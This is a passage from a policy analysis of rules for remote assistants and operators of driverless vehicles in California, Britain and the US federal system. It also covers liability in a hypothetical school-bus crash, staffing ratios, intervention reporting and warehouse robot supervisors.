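| State permit | Not required | Required |
| Driving licence | Any valid licence | Valid for the vehicle type and held for at least three years |
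| Driving record | No requirement | At most one violation point, and no drink- or drug-driving conviction in ten years |
| Training | Certification for each type of request | Certification for each type of driving task |

California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* applies the same requirements to commercial services. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), the department confirmed to a legislative committee that "any valid licence" includes a foreign one. Waymo can therefore keep using its staff in the Philippines.

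Remote staff in both jobs must be able to stop the vehicle in its current path and keep it there. That power could prevent another dragging like the one in San Francisco, but only if the assistant connects before the car moves off. The company must continuously monitor the vehicle's status and its communication link, but the rules do not require anyone to watch the road.

To get a permit, a company must submit a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that its vehicles are safe enough. The company must describe what triggers a request for remote assistance, how quickly staff respond, the average and maximum latency, and how it decides how many assistants to have on duty. The department will see some of the figures that companies withheld from Senator Markey, although companies can ask the department to keep trade secrets from the public. The required information does not include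 the number of requests per mile.

California's rules on how driverless-car companies must respond to emergency services come from a 2024 state law, passed after San Francisco's public safety officials raised concerns about the cars. During the city's power cut in December 2025, before the rules took effect, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more, the California State Assembly reports. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes. Since July 1, 2026, companies have had to answer such calls within 30 seconds, using staff who know the vehicle's situation. Police and firefighters beside a car must be able to reach those staff just as quickly through a voice link. If officials declare an area closed, the company has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid it.

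These deadlines cover only the first response, so a company can answer in 30 seconds and still take half an hour to move the car. At 25 mph, a car can travel 1.3 kilometres in the two minutes allowed for it to receive an order to avoid an area.

California used to ban driverless vehicles above 10,000 pounds (4.5 tonnes) but now allows driverless trucks on suitable routes. A truck developer must complete 500,000 test miles with a driver and another 500,000 without one before starting commercial service. Up to 400,000 miles in each phase may come from other states, so Aurora's experience in Texas could cover most of the requirement. If a road closure forces a truck onto another route, remote staff must not rely only on ordinary mapping apps, which do not show where heavy trucks are legal. They may use the alternative route to keep the truck moving for safety, but not to save a delivery.

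Remote truck drivers must follow truckers' limits on working hours, which allow at most 11 hours of driving in a 14-hour period. Remote assistants have no such limit. Aurora's specialists work 12-hour shifts, and because they only advise, they would need only an ordinary licence and the company's training.

A third set of duties started 120 days after the rules took effect, which was late August 2026 if counted from their adoption. Companies must report each month how often a driverless vehicle stopped in a traffic lane and needed someone to retrieve it or drive it away. The reports include how long each stop lasted and whether remote assistance had already failed. They replace California's old reports on disengagements, the occasions when a vehicle left autonomous mode because of a failure or a safety concern.

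California can also restrict a fleet without suspending or revoking the operator's permit. Those were its only options in August 2023, when Cruise's cars blocked emergency crews, so it had to negotiate a voluntary 50% cut in Cruise's fleet. It can now order such a cut, limit where and when cars drive, or require a person on board. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) also lists speed and weather limits.

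The law firm Covington expected challenges to the rules. The Teamsters, a union that represents truck drivers, promised legal action. Some requirements for vehicle equipment, such as the voice link, may also conflict with federal authority over vehicle design.

### Britain's licensed operator

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 divides responsibility between two roles, which one company may hold together. The authorised self-driving entity, typically the manufacturer or software developer, is responsible for how the vehicle drives. If the vehicle can travel with no "user in charge", meaning nobody on board who could take over, a licensed operator must oversee the trip. The operator's duties include detecting and responding to problems.

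A licensed operator must have a good reputation, enough money and the ability to do the job. The Act leaves the details to regulations, including any rules on staff qualifications, response times or the number of vehicles per person. The Act makes the company responsible for oversight, whereas German law gives duties to employees in a named role. A company that hides safety information from the regulator can commit a crime, and the offence is more serious if someone later dies or is seriously injured. This offence addresses conduct like Cruise's incomplete crash reports.

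The Act became law in May 2024, but most of the system it sets up depends on further regulations. The government plans to implement it fully, including operator licensing, in the second half of 2027. In June 2025 the government decided to bring forward a separate permit scheme for automated taxi and bus services, so that companies could start small pilots without a safety driver in spring 2026. Those permits cover passenger services and do not create the role of licensed operator.

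### A wrong answer about a school bus

Suppose a driverless car stops for a school bus and prompts a remote agent to say whether the bus's signals are active. The agent wrongly answers "No", as in the Austin case, but this time the car drives on and injures a child.

The traffic rules already differ. California requires drivers to stay stopped while the bus's red lights flash. In Germany, cars may pass a school bus with its hazard lights on at walking pace, if they leave enough room for the children. Britain has no special stopping rule, so the question would be whether a careful driver would have passed. Suppose the car broke whichever rule applied:

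| | Who may have broken a duty | Who pays the child |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | The supervisor, for an unsafe approval, and the manufacturer, if the car should have recognised the signals | The keeper's insurer, without proof of fault |
| California | The company, for the traffic violation and any failure in training or assignment | Whoever the child's lawyers can show was negligent or made a defective product |
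| Britain, once the Act fully applies | The self-driving entity, for the driving, and the operator, if it handled the problem badly | The car's insurer, without proof of fault |

The individual agent's legal duty is clearest in Germany. If the pictures showed that the signals were on, the agent approved an unsafe manoeuvre and may be liable for negligence. If a passing car hid the stop arm, the agent should have withheld approval, because the data were insufficient for a judgement. The German system does not clearly cover the Austin question, however, because the question was about a fact, not a proposed manoeuvre. A court would have to decide whether "No" counted as approval when the car treated it as permission to go.

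California's rules on remote staff bind the company. If the company had trained the agent and certified them for this type of question, a wrong answer would not by itself break the rules. Sending the question to someone without that certification would. The company has also certified that its ADS is designed to obey traffic law, and a police officer who saw the car pass the bus could issue a notice of noncompliance. The company would have to send the notice to the department within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marked it as urgent. The notice has no set penalty, whereas a human driver would get a fine.

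The child's family would seek compensation under ordinary California law. An employer is generally liable for an employee's negligence at work, so the family could collect from the agent's employer instead of the agent. If the agent worked for a contractor, the family might also have to show that the robotaxi company controlled the work or was itself negligent in order to hold that company liable. The company could argue that the agent caused the crash, and the agent's employer could argue that the car should not have relied on a single answer, but both could be partly at fault.

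In Britain, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 makes the insurer pay first when a vehicle that is driving itself causes an accident. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the company responsible. This helps the injured person, who does not have to find out whether software or a person made the mistake, but it delays the dispute over fault until the insurer's claim, when the public may learn less about it. The regulator could separately investigate and fine the self-driving entity and the operator.

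If the child had stepped back in time, nobody would have a claim for injury in any of the three places, but the regulators could still act. In California, the department could restrict the company's permit if it found an "unreasonable risk", which Covington points out the rules do not define. To make that finding, the department would need to learn that a remote agent had answered wrongly. The monthly reports on stopped vehicles would not show this, because the car did not get stuck.

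### The US federal position

No federal standard covered the training, licences or response times of remote assistants when Senator Markey published his findings on March 31, 2026. According to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*, he asked NHTSA to investigate the companies' practices and said he was working on a law with "strong, enforceable regulations". Neither step required the companies to change their practices.

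NHTSA requires crash reports and can act against vehicle defects. It also encourages companies to publish safety assessments, but these are voluntary, and the agency does not approve them. This system deals mainly with equipment, so it is poorly suited to addressing a remote agent's inadequate training. States traditionally license drivers, so California could regulate remote staff more easily than it could regulate a car's design. A federal law could set minimum standards for every state or replace California's rules with weaker ones.

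### Ratios, licences and reporting

A fixed staffing ratio would be easy to check, stop companies from cutting staff to save money, and leave spare capacity for surges. But the right ratio depends on how often vehicles need help. China's guideline sets a minimum of about one operator for every three cars. Under that rule, Waymo's fleet of 3,000 cars would have needed 1,000 people on duty instead of about 70. They would have cleared the requests in the earlier power-cut example in 3 minutes instead of 43. On an ordinary day with one request per 100 miles, however, each person would get a request about every four hours. People who wait that long may answer less well, and the company would have little reason to build cars that need less help.

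A limit on waiting times would address the harm more directly. California's 30-second rule does this for emergency services, and a similar rule could cover cars that are blocking traffic. Companies could meet it by adding staff or reducing the number of requests. The rule would also need a check on accuracy, since an agent under time pressure can give a wrong answer.

The best argument for requiring local driving licences is accountability. A state can check a local driver's record and suspend the licence, but it has little power over someone abroad. A local test also gives some evidence that the driver knows the road rules. Yet most of a driving test concerns controlling a car, which remote assistants do not do, and the agent who gave the wrong answer in Austin was in Michigan. A test on the questions that cars send to assistants, with the results available to regulators, would be better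 evidence of competence. The case for a licence is much stronger for remote drivers, because they steer and brake in local traffic.

Mandatory reporting of interventions would let outsiders check claims that vehicles rarely need help. Companies reasonably object that a simple count would mislead. Suppose one company's cars send a request every 10 miles but need the answer only 1% of the time, while another's send one every 100 miles and always need it. The first company would report ten times as many requests per mile, although its cars need help only once every 1,000 miles, a tenth as often as the second company's.

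A count of requests could also make driving more dangerous. If regulators or newspapers ranked companies by it, engineers could improve their company's rank by making cars request help less often, even when they should. This is a stronger reason to improve the measures than to publish none. Companies could report how often a vehicle could not continue without an answer, how long it waited, and how often a later review found the answer wrong. California's reports on stopped vehicles cover only part of this, because they omit every case in which advice, right or wrong, got the car moving again.

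### Supervisors of warehouse robots

Workplace law puts most duties on the employer. In the United States, OSHA has no standard specifically for robots, so it relies on its machinery rules and on employers' general duty to remove serious recognised hazards. Before a technician services a robot, the employer must make sure its power is cut off and locked out. Normally only the worker who applied the lock may remove it, so a remote supervisor cannot decide to restart the robot. Forklift drivers need training, and an evaluation at least every three years, but no rule requires similar qualifications for someone who watches a robot fleet on a screen.

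The EU's new Machinery Regulation, due to apply from January 2027, is more specific about autonomous mobile machines, though it binds manufacturers, not supervisors. Such a machine must alert its supervisor to dangerous situations that require intervention. The supervisor may remotely stop it, restart it or move it to a safe position, but only while they can see the area where it moves, directly or through cameras. The machine's safety functions must keep working whatever the supervisor orders. Similarly, the warehouse safety standards require a truck to stop for a person without waiting for the fleet software.
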